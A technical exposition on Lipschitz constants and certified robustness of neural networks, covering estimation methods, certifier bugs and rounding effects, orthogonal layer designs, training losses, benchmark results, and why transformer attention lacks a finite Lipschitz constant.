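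### Estimates from sampled slopes

Weng and colleagues designed the CLEVER score for networks too large for a proved bound. For an input and a competing class, the program draws random points in a ball around the input. At each point, it computes how steep the difference is between the scores of the predicted class and the competing class. It divides the points into batches, keeps the steepest slope from each, and fits a probability distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima. That upper end is the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score is the margin at the input divided by this estimate, capped at the radius of the ball.

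As with other sampled estimates, the largest slope found can't exceed the true constant. The fitted upper end may be higher, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the true constant.

The one-input network ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 0.1) shows how sampling can fail. Its slope is 1000 on 0.5% of the interval from −0.01 to 0.01 and 0 on the rest. A hundred random points from this interval all miss the steep part with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61. Every sampled slope is then 0, so a statistical fit to the samples cannot recover the Lipschitz constant of 1000.

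Random sampling can miss a short interval where a network is steep. With one input, taking more samples solves this problem, but the difficulty grows quickly with the number of inputs. If a network is steep only where each of three inputs falls in an interval 1/200 as long as its search range, the steep region is one eight-millionth of the search region. An attacker who follows the network's gradients may still find a region that random sampling misses.

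Zhou and colleagues cite failures of CLEVER on small networks that Jordan and Dimakis found. Finding such failures requires trustworthy values for comparison, which is one reason to develop guaranteed methods even if they are too slow for large networks. The theory behind Jordan and Dimakis's own method is valid, but Zhou and colleagues found that rounding made its program inaccurate too.

### Approaching the spectral norm from above

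Even the product bound can be too low when computed, because programs approximate each spectral norm. The usual method, power iteration, starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it by MᵀMv, where Mᵀ is the matrix M with its rows and columns exchanged. The vector turns towards the direction that M stretches most, and the estimate is ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. The spectral norm is the largest value of this ratio over all nonzero vectors, so stopping after a finite number of steps almost always gives an estimate that is too low.

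Small errors accumulate over the layers. If power iteration underestimates each of nine norms by 1 per cent, the product is 8.6 per cent too low, and δ is 9.5 per cent too large.

Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces the matrix M by MᵀM. Each replacement squares the spectral norm. After n replacements, the program computes the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and then takes the square root n times. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the result is an upper bound on the spectral norm of the original matrix.

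For the matrix diag(2, 1), whose spectral norm is 2, and the starting vector (1, 1), the methods give these estimates.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If power iteration starts from (0, 1), its estimate stays at 1 however long it runs. A random start is unlikely to get stuck this way, but a start close to (0, 1) delays convergence.

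Twelve steps of Gram iteration are usually enough. The Frobenius norm of a 128 by 128 matrix is at most √128 (about 11.3) times its spectral norm, and twelve successive square roots reduce a factor of 11.3 to 1.0006. Murray found that without any iteration, the Frobenius norm overestimated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16. Over all the layers, this would have increased the product of the norms by a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ and made every certificate useless.

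The program must also ensure that its own rounding does not make the bound too small. Tobler and colleagues cut the entries to 16 decimal places after each step and add a bound on the resulting error. They calculate square roots by Heron's method, which starts with a number r that is at least √x and repeatedly replaces it with the average of r and x/r. This average is never below √x, so the program can stop at any time and still have an upper bound.

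### Flaws in a reference certifier

The flaws that Tobler and colleagues found in the published software of Leino and colleagues came from three separate faults.

One error was in power iteration. The program divides the vector by its length after every step to keep it from growing or shrinking, but first adds 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights are small, the vector's length can be far below 10⁻⁹, so the vector shrinks at every step and the estimated norm comes out too small.

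To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier with no protection against attacks, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. Since 2 × ReLU(x/2) = ReLU(x), this changes neither the network's outputs nor its true Lipschitz constant, but the program's estimate of the constant became tiny. In this demonstration, mentioned earlier, the reported certified robust accuracy was 98.42 per cent at radius 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the MNIST test set.

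The program also compared scores incorrectly. It should have excluded only the winning class when looking for the strongest rival, but it excluded every class whose score equalled the highest. If all the scores were equal, no rival remained, and the program certified the decision at any radius, although the true certified radius is 0 because the input lies on a decision boundary. The researchers used a gradient search to find inputs whose scores were all 0 for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs.

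The remaining fault came from floating-point arithmetic, which rounds very small numbers to 0. For a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the software calculated a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified every input at every radius.

Tobler and colleagues consider the software adequate for training robust networks but not for certifying them in critical applications. They wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code. The proof covers both the formula and the program, but it assumes a few standard facts about matrices. For the digit network trained for robustness, the share of images certified was only 0.02 percentage points lower with the verified program than with the original software.

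### Rounding in the network itself

Even a perfect certifier may prove a statement about a different function from the one deployed. The theory assumes exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds after each operation. Murray points out that the rounded network is not Lipschitz, because two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still have outputs that differ by a fixed rounding step.

A Lipschitz bound may be loose enough to cover these errors. Murray tested this on the networks that Tobler and colleagues had certified, running them in float32, a common format with about seven significant digits. A search found pairs of inputs that refuted certificates, but only at radii between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, a search from the certified test images found no counterexample for the normally trained networks.

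An attacker who controls the weights can make the errors much larger. Murray added 1,000,000 to the output of each neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and changed the last layer's biases to cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic, this hardly changes the network. But in float32, the numbers just above 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so adding 1,000,000 to 0.3 and subtracting it again gives 0.3125.

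The altered network still classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, down from 98.40 per cent. The exact-arithmetic certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at radius 0.3, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes to the clothing and CIFAR-10 networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates. All three counts are minimums, since the search can miss counterexamples.

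Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. Let m̂ be the score lead of the chosen class over a rival in the rounded network at x, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of that score difference in the exact network. Let E₀ bound the rounding error in the lead at x, and let E₁ bound it at any input x′ within δ of x. The argument for such an x′ has three steps.

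1. The exact lead at x is at least m̂ − E₀.
2. The exact lead at x′ is at least m̂ − E₀ − Lδ.
3. The rounded lead at x′ is at least m̂ − E₀ − Lδ − E₁.

The decision is therefore safe if m̂ > Lδ + E₀ + E₁ for every rival.

To find E₀ and E₁, the program tracks the rounding error through the network. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by roughly the layer's spectral norm and adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The program must also prove that no number within the ball becomes too large for the number format. If the network has not yet been deployed, the program can tighten the allowance by running the network at higher precision and measuring how much the results differ.

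The table gives the certified robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Test images and radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Float32 rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because its images have many large entries and the certified radius is small. The rounding allowance grows with the Euclidean length of the image, which can be about 200 times the radius. A network of the same design for handwritten characters, where this ratio was about 35, lost less than one percentage point. The allowance caused no loss on any network in float64, which has about sixteen significant digits, but in float16, which has about three, the method certified no images.

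Murray also compared the method with ERAN, a verifier that tracks ranges of values through the network and accounts for rounding. On CIFAR-10, ERAN's certified accuracy fell from 41.26 per cent in exact arithmetic to 3.00 per cent with float32 rounding, even though Murray had modified it to allow for less rounding error than a sound float32 guarantee requires. ERAN also checked a smaller region around each image.

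Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program, written with the help of generative AI. The certifier rejected every false certificate found in the earlier searches. The machine-checked proofs assume standard rounding, which some common software does not follow. TensorFlow, for example, replaces extremely small float32 results with 0. Murray extends the theory to this case on paper, but not to the specialised kernels and low-precision accelerators on which many networks run.

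## Building a network with a known constant

If designers keep every layer 1-Lipschitz during training, the product bound gives L ≤ 1 for the whole network, so they don't have to search for L afterwards. An input with margin m then has a certified radius of at least m/√2, which can be calculated from a single run of the network. For this radius to be large enough to be useful, training must produce large margins, and the layers must not shrink differences between inputs more than necessary.

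### Why orthogonal layers make the product bound tight

The simplest way to make a linear layer 1-Lipschitz is to divide its weight matrix by its spectral norm. In the earlier example with the matrices diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), this gives diag(1, 0.01) and diag(0.01, 1). The product bound is now 1, but the network outputs 0.01·ReLU(x₁) and 0.01·ReLU(x₂), so its true constant is 0.01. A certificate that uses L = 1 therefore gives a radius a hundred times smaller than one that uses the true constant.

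Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. Then ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖², so W preserves the length of every vector and has Lipschitz constant 1. The product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its Lipschitz constant is also 1, which equals the product of the linear layers' constants.

Orthogonal layers also help with training, because gradients pass backwards through the same matrices. If each of 32 layers shrinks some direction by a factor of 0.9, together they shrink it to 3 per cent of its length, and the early layers receive almost no signal from that direction. *LipSSD* (2026), on a 1-Lipschitz object detector, therefore keeps all of each layer's stretching factors close to 1, not only the largest.

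### Three ways to obtain orthogonal weights

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm and β sets the strength of the penalty. Brau and colleagues work out what a gradient step on this penalty does when β and the step size are both ½. It replaces W by W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which turns each stretching factor s into s(3 − s²)/2. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999.

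Training also minimizes the classification loss, however, so the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal. Their norms may slightly exceed 1, and the excess accumulates over the layers, so a network trained with this penalty still needs a proved bound on each norm.

Another approach is to train a free matrix θ and use W = Φ(θ) in the network, where the map Φ gives an orthogonal matrix for every θ. Let A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, which means that Aᵀ = −A. Two common maps are

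- the Cayley transform, Φ(θ) = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)
- the matrix exponential, Φ(θ) = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The matrix exp(A) is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse. The Cayley matrix is orthogonal too, since its transpose, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, is its inverse. In two dimensions, A has one free parameter, a. The exponential rotates the plane by a radians and the Cayley transform by 2·arctan(a), so a = 1 gives rotations of about 57 and 90 degrees.

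With this approach, ordinary gradient descent on θ can never break the bound. But the program has to compute Φ, and differentiate through it, for every layer at every training step. After training, it can usually compute W once and store it.

Convolutions make this harder. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in a picture, and the corresponding matrix is enormous. One solution is a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the picture's edges into a separate small matrix for each frequency. The program applies Φ to each of these matrices, but the network then needs Fourier transforms even after training.

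*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead changes the optimiser. It starts with orthogonal matrices and makes only updates that preserve orthogonality. The basic update has two steps.

1. Compute the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to W, and form the skew-symmetric matrix S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW).
2. Replace W by W·exp(−ηS), where η is the step size.

Since exp(−ηS) is orthogonal, the new W is orthogonal too. The steps are small, so a few terms of the series approximate the exponential well. If the Frobenius norm of ηS is below 0.05, the program stops the series at the squared term. Such a step can stretch some directions by a factor of up to about 1 + 2·10⁻⁷, which could add up to 2 per cent over 100,000 steps. The program therefore resets W to the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training data.

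This optimiser works for matrices but not for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. At each position in the image, a layer stores one number per channel. LipNeXt shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of the four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. A shift that wraps around the edges only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves all distances. Without shifts, the network can't relate neighbouring parts of an image, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent.

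Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrapping preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem is true if the picture is at least twice as wide and high as the kernel, a condition they omit. On a picture three pixels wide, a kernel with the single non-zero row (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves all distances.

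LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a number format with fewer than three significant digits, so a guarantee for the network as deployed would also have to account for rounding error.

### Activation functions and residual connections

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so it can discard much of the difference between two inputs even when the weights are orthogonal. For example, |x| is 1-Lipschitz, and the usual ReLU network for it is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its weights form a column (1, −1) and a row (1, 1), each with norm √2. Dividing both by √2 makes the layers 1-Lipschitz but halves the output to |x|/2.

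GroupSort, an activation function that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2019, divides a layer's numbers into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves the length of a vector, and it never moves two vectors further apart. With groups of two, a network can compute |x| exactly:

1. The first layer turns x into (x, −x)/√2.
2. Sorting in descending order gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
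3. The row (1, −1)/√2 turns this into |x|.

A network can also keep ReLU and add a residual connection, which carries a layer's input past the layer and combines it with the output. The ordinary form, x + g(x), can have a Lipschitz constant of 2 even if g is 1-Lipschitz. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, subtract a specially scaled term instead:

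h(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

Where no neuron is at its switching point, the derivative of the subtracted term is (2/‖W‖²)·WᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. This derivative is symmetric, with eigenvalues between 0 and 2. Subtracting it from I leaves eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so h is 1-Lipschitz. With one input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|. ReLU could not do this at full size without the residual connection.

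Meunier and colleagues derive this layer from the differential equation dx/dt = −∇f(x) + Ax, where f is convex and A is skew-symmetric. The distance between any two solutions never increases. A short enough step along −∇f gives the residual layer. The Ax part needs a different method, because a plain step from x to x + Ax lengthens every vector that A doesn't map to zero. Solving this part exactly gives the matrix exponential, and approximating it with the midpoint rule gives the Cayley transform.

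Brau and colleagues report two results on which functions such networks can represent. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with weights bounded in the maximum norm can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, but the result doesn't immediately carry over to the Euclidean norm. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded domain. Both results cover functions with a single output. The question is apparently still open for functions with several outputs, such as the digit classifier.

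The choice of activation function matters even more when input distance is measured in the maximum norm. Zhang and colleagues consider networks with norm-bounded layers and activation functions that act on each number separately, as ReLU does. When such a network approximates the largest of d inputs between 0 and 1, its error is at least ½ − 1/(2d) for some input values. For 784 inputs this is 0.4994, barely below the maximum error of 0.5 from always outputting ½.

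Classification has the same problem. Suppose the task is to recognise whether a black-and-white picture with d pixels contains any white pixel. Some 1-Lipschitz classifier has a certified radius of ½ on every such picture. But for some sets of these pictures, no network of the kind Zhang and colleagues consider has a certified radius above 1/(2d) on every picture in the set. For 784 pixels, that limit is about 0.0006, less than one grey level. GroupSort removes the limit because it compares numbers with each other, but a network that sorts only pairs may need a depth proportional to d.

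### Training for large margins

Rescaling the scores changes the margin and L by the same factor and leaves the certified radius unchanged, so training must increase the margin while L stays fixed. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that softmax assigns to the correct class. For 1-Lipschitz networks, researchers often subtract an offset c from the correct class's score and then divide all scores by a temperature T before computing the cross-entropy. Brau and colleagues give a version that also multiplies the result by T.

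With two classes, let u be the correct class's score minus the other class's score. The loss is then T·log(1 + exp(−(u − c)/T)), and it pushes u upwards with a force of 1/(1 + exp((u − c)/T)). The table compares this force for a misclassified picture and a correctly classified one.

| Temperature T | Offset c | Force at u = −0.3 | Force at u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
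| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

At temperature 1, a misclassified picture contributes only slightly more gradient than a correctly classified one, so training may leave difficult pictures misclassified to increase the margins of easy ones. At 0.05, nearly all the gradient comes from misclassified pictures, which improves accuracy but leaves small margins. The offset restores some of the gradient from correctly classified pictures until their margins are well above c. A typical choice for c is the margin needed to certify the desired radius, such as the 0.2 calculated earlier for L = 1 and a radius of 36/255.

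Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, in *Pay attention to your loss* (2022), attribute much of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks to the default temperature of 1. After adjusting the loss, they reached 88.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network. (Their parameter τ multiplies the scores, so a large τ corresponds to a low temperature.)

Lowering the temperature to 1/32 has the same effect on the loss as multiplying the scores by 32, which raises L from 1 to 32. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) therefore drop the temperature and adjust L during training, choosing it by calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct.

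After each pass through the training data, their program uses separate pictures to find the temperature T* that would best calibrate the network's probabilities, then divides L by T*. L therefore falls when the network is overconfident, because T* is then above 1, and rises when it is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3 per cent of each other.

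The table gives results, in per cent, for networks of the same design. The calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 23.0 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 13.5 |
| L = 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 3.2 |
| L = 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 1.6 |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
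| LiST, no offset | 86.6 | 34.5 | 0.8 |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9 | 63.1 | 1.2 |

Too much pressure for large margins can be counterproductive, since L = 1 does worse than L = 4 in every column. The network with L = 128 is the most accurate in the table, but it has almost no useful certificates even though its Lipschitz constant is bounded.

LiST spares the user a search over L and produces probabilities that roughly match how often the predictions are correct. However, it doesn't maximize certified accuracy. Without an offset, it certifies far fewer pictures than L = 4 does, so a user who mainly wants certificates still has to choose an offset. The result without an offset is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists 25.8 per cent instead of 34.5 for what appears to be the same setting.

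### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives results for networks trained without extra images. The last three columns give the percentage certified robust accuracy at three Euclidean radii.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
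| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so changing each by one grey level moves the picture by about 55/255. The certificates at 36/255 therefore don't cover brightening the whole picture by one level, and those at 108/255 don't cover brightening it by two.

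AOL, which Prach and Lampert proposed in 2022, is the least accurate network in the table but has the most certified answers at the largest radius. Its layers use the weight matrix W = θD^(−1/2), where D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th diagonal entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. This keeps the spectral norm of W at or below 1 without making W exactly orthogonal.

AOL's lead at 108/255 probably comes more from its loss than from this formula. Brau and colleagues credit Prach and Lampert with adding the temperature to the loss, and note that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce ordinary accuracy. Lai and colleagues tested seven other ways of bounding the layers, all with added computer-generated pictures. Certified accuracy at 108/255 ranged only from 52.2 to 54.5 per cent, and the Cayley network, the weakest in the table above, reached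 54.3. Improving the loss and the data may therefore help more than changing the type of layer.

ImageNet, with photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder. A LipNeXt network with two billion parameters classified 57.0 per cent of the test pictures correctly, and 41.2 per cent were both correct and certified at radius 36/255. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for radius 1, and it reached 41.0 per cent accuracy and 22.4 per cent certified accuracy. Without extra pictures, the best earlier certified accuracies in their comparison were 37.6 per cent at radius 36/255 and 14.2 per cent at radius 1. No single network achieves both of the new results, so a user has to choose a radius before training.

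Enlarging a network improves some results but not all. In tests at radius 1 on 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent, but doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers changed it only from 26.9 to 26.8 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt has better accuracy than the smaller one but fewer certified answers at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this decline to robust overfitting, in which a network's margins on the training images don't carry over to new ones.

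### The cost in accuracy

In the experiments of Chiron and colleagues, an ordinary network classified 93.0 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, but only 0.3 per cent under attacks within a radius of 0.5. The most accurate 1-Lipschitz network in the comparison by Hu and colleagues is 8 points less accurate than the ordinary network, although its design also differs in other ways. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked pictures, gave 87.0 per cent accuracy and 61.9 per cent under attack. LiST with an offset of 3 was worse on both measures, at 76.9 and 53.0 per cent, but unlike adversarial training it provides certificates.

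Béthune and colleagues argue that the Lipschitz bound itself does not reduce accuracy. If g is any network with Lipschitz constant L, then g/L is 1-Lipschitz and makes the same decisions. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so the bound doesn't stop a network from learning a very complicated decision boundary. But g/L has the same certified radii as g, and for an ordinary network these are usually tiny. The drop in accuracy must therefore come from requiring large margins.

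Some of this cost can be unavoidable. By the earlier midpoint argument, no classifier can be correct on two pictures from different classes a distance 2r apart and also stable beyond r around each. But if all pictures of different classes are at least 2r apart, accuracy and robustness up to r are compatible. With two classes, let d₁(x) and d₂(x) be the distances from x to the nearest picture in each, and consider the score

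f(x) = (d₂(x) − d₁(x))/2.

Each distance is 1-Lipschitz, so f is too. At any picture in class 1, d₁ = 0 and d₂ ≥ 2r, so f is at least r. At any picture in class 2, f is at most −r. The sign of f therefore classifies every picture correctly, with a certified radius of r.

Yang and colleagues (2020) use this kind of argument in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* to show that when classes are well separated, there is an accurate classifier with a small local Lipschitz constant. They found that classes in common image datasets, including CIFAR-10, are separated by more than the usual attack radii. They conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict, and that current training methods cause the observed trade-off.

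Computing the score f requires the distance to every picture that could belong to each class, but a training program has only a sample. A new picture of a cat may be closer to a training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat, even if the two classes are well separated. So the existence of f doesn't show that anyone can learn it from 50,000 examples.

Experiments with more data support the view that limited data cause much of the loss in accuracy. When Hu and colleagues added computer-generated pictures to the training set, the larger LipNeXt's accuracy rose from 85.0 to 88.2 per cent, and its certified accuracy at 108/255 rose from 43.3 to 54.9 per cent. Both could not have improved if there were a strict trade-off between them. But large gains may require far more data. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds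 about 5 per cent to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the set again.

Béthune and colleagues are more optimistic about overfitting. They prove that the family of 1-Lipschitz classifiers that abstain whenever their certified radius is below r has a finite VC dimension, however many neurons the classifiers have. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way, and learning theory uses it to bound how many training examples are enough. They conclude that a network can be arbitrarily large without risking overfitting, as long as r is suitable. But the theorem gives no practical guarantee against overfitting for the box of digit pictures with r = 0.2, because a volume calculation puts the VC dimension there above 10⁹⁰⁰.

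They also show that the trade-off can be severe under a different training goal. Suppose training maximises the average certified radius, counting the radius as negative for wrong answers. The best classifier may then misclassify many pictures to gain large radii on others. For some pairs of classes that don't overlap, its error rate is close to one half.

### A lower bound for networks that fit noisy labels

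The number of parameters can also limit how small L can be. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke consider a network with p parameters that fits n noisy examples with d inputs each. They prove that, with high probability, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

√(nd/p).

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The inputs come from a distribution, or a mixture of not too many distributions, on which every Lipschitz function is almost constant with high probability. Uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres have this property.
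- The labels contain noise that the inputs don't determine, and the network's training error is clearly below the noise level, so it has memorised some of the noise.
- The network's output depends smoothly on its parameters, which are not extremely large.

The proof starts with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. On such inputs, the function's values typically differ from their average by only about L/√d, so the probability that it matches the noise in n labels is roughly exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of matching the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

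CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. If we ignore the unspecified constant and logarithmic factors, a network with one million parameters needs L ≥ 12.4, and one with 64 million needs L ≥ 1.55. With two classes labelled 1 and −1, a score of 1 gives a certified radius of 1/L when L is the known constant. This radius is therefore at most about 0.08 for the smaller network and 0.65 for the larger one. About three million parameters would be enough for the bound to allow a radius of 36/255.

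All the CIFAR-10 networks in the table above are much larger than that, so this bound probably doesn't explain their shortfall in certified accuracy at 36/255. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real photographs may not satisfy the first assumption and CIFAR-10 labels contain little noise. If the labels contain no noise, the bound doesn't apply. For example, a constant function with L = 0 fits any number of examples that all have the same label.

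The bound is also consistent with the experiment in which a 1-Lipschitz network learned random labels. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem is about fitting the numerical values 1 and −1, whereas accuracy requires only that the correct class have the highest score, however small the margin. A 1-Lipschitz network can therefore memorise random labels with very small margins, but its certified radii will then be very small too.

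## Functions with no usable Lipschitz constant

Every layer considered so far has a finite Lipschitz constant, so multiplying the constants gives a bound for the whole network. This method fails for the attention layers of transformers, which are used in today's language models and many image models. An attention layer is continuous, but it has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. It is also not uniformly continuous on such inputs, because no single δ works for all of them.

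### Why attention is not uniformly continuous

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Self-attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens in the sequence, multiplied by a matrix. For tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the i-th output is

V·Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp((Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ)/√k).

Here Q, K and V are learned matrices, k is the number of rows in Q, and the weights Pᵢ₁, …, Pᵢₙ add up to 1. This version is called dot-product attention because it uses the dot product of Qxᵢ and Kxⱼ.

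The simplest case already shows the problem. Let every token be a single number, let all three matrices equal 1, and take the tokens t, R and −R. The first output is

f(t) = (t·e^(t²) + R·e^(tR) − R·e^(−tR)) / (e^(t²) + e^(tR) + e^(−tR)).

At t = 0, all three weights are 1/3 and the output is 0. The slope there is (1 + 2R²)/3.

| R | Slope at t = 0 | Output at t = 1/R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
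| 10 | 67 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 57.5 |

The slope grows without limit, so no Lipschitz constant exists. The last column shows that the function is not uniformly continuous either, which does not follow from unlimited slope alone, since the square root has unlimited slope and is uniformly continuous. Moving the first token from 0 to 1/R moves its output by about 0.58R when R is large. For ε = 1, any δ therefore fails once R is large enough, because the input moves by less than δ and the output by more than 1.

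Softmax, which produces the weights, has a Lipschitz constant of only ½ on its own, but attention applies it to products of tokens. When t changes, the product tR changes R times as fast, and the weights then shift between tokens that are far apart. Together, these two effects produce the factor R².

In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz in any p-norm unless one of its matrices is zero. Their proof places one token at zero, so that it gives every token the same attention weight, and shows that the slope then grows with the variance of the tokens. The result still holds when biases are added to the products.

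The steep regions can be very narrow. With R = 10, the slope in the example is 67 at t = 0 but about 0.009 at t = 1, where nearly all the weight is on the token 10. A random search could easily miss such a narrow steep region, as with the ReLU network that was steep on only 0.5 per cent of an interval.

### Bounding the inputs

Attention is Lipschitz on a closed and bounded box because its slopes are continuous and therefore have a maximum there. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats this restriction as unimportant in practice, because a transformer has only finitely many possible inputs and a finite set is bounded. Kim and colleagues are more cautious because the constant on the box may still be too large to be useful.

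Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, calculated how large it can be. If each of n tokens has Euclidean length at most R, they prove that

L ≤ √3·‖V‖·√(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n), where A = KᵀQ/√k.

The bound grows like R² with the size of the tokens and like √n with the length of the sequence. For the three tokens in the example, it is about 625 at R = 10 and 62,450 at R = 100, both roughly nine times the slopes at t = 0. For ε = 0.1 and R = 10, it guarantees δ = 0.00016, while no Lipschitz bound could guarantee more than 0.1/67, or about 0.0015.

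The factor √n arises because many tokens may attend to the same one. Suppose V is the identity matrix and all n tokens put nearly all their weight on one token. If that token moves by a small distance s and the weights hardly change, every output moves by about s, and the whole list of outputs moves by about s√n in the Euclidean norm. Castin and colleagues prove that growth of order √n occurs in the worst case unless the sequence is extremely long. They found that realistic sequences for BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, were well below that length.

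A different bound, ‖V‖(1 + 3‖A‖R²)·exp(2‖A‖R²), does not depend on n. For R = 10 and matrices of norm 1, it is about 2·10⁸⁹. Castin and colleagues warn that dividing an attention layer by this bound to make it 1-Lipschitz would drastically reduce what the layer can express on shorter sequences. Their first bound is better suited to models with a fixed sequence length, such as image transformers that always cut a picture into the same number of patches.

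On real text, the local Lipschitz constant grows more slowly with sequence length n than in the worst case. Castin and colleagues fed extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles to several attention layers. In most of these experiments, the constant grew roughly like the fourth root of n, so a sequence 16 times as long was about twice as sensitive. On inputs they constructed to be difficult, it grew like √n. In the trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because longer sequences also had larger token vectors.

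Most transformers already limit R through normalisation, which rescales every token before attention uses it. RMSNorm, for example, divides a token by its length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. The largest possible R then depends only on those learned numbers and the number of coordinates. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) suggests projecting the tokens onto a ball of fixed radius, and a designer could control the constant by choosing that radius.

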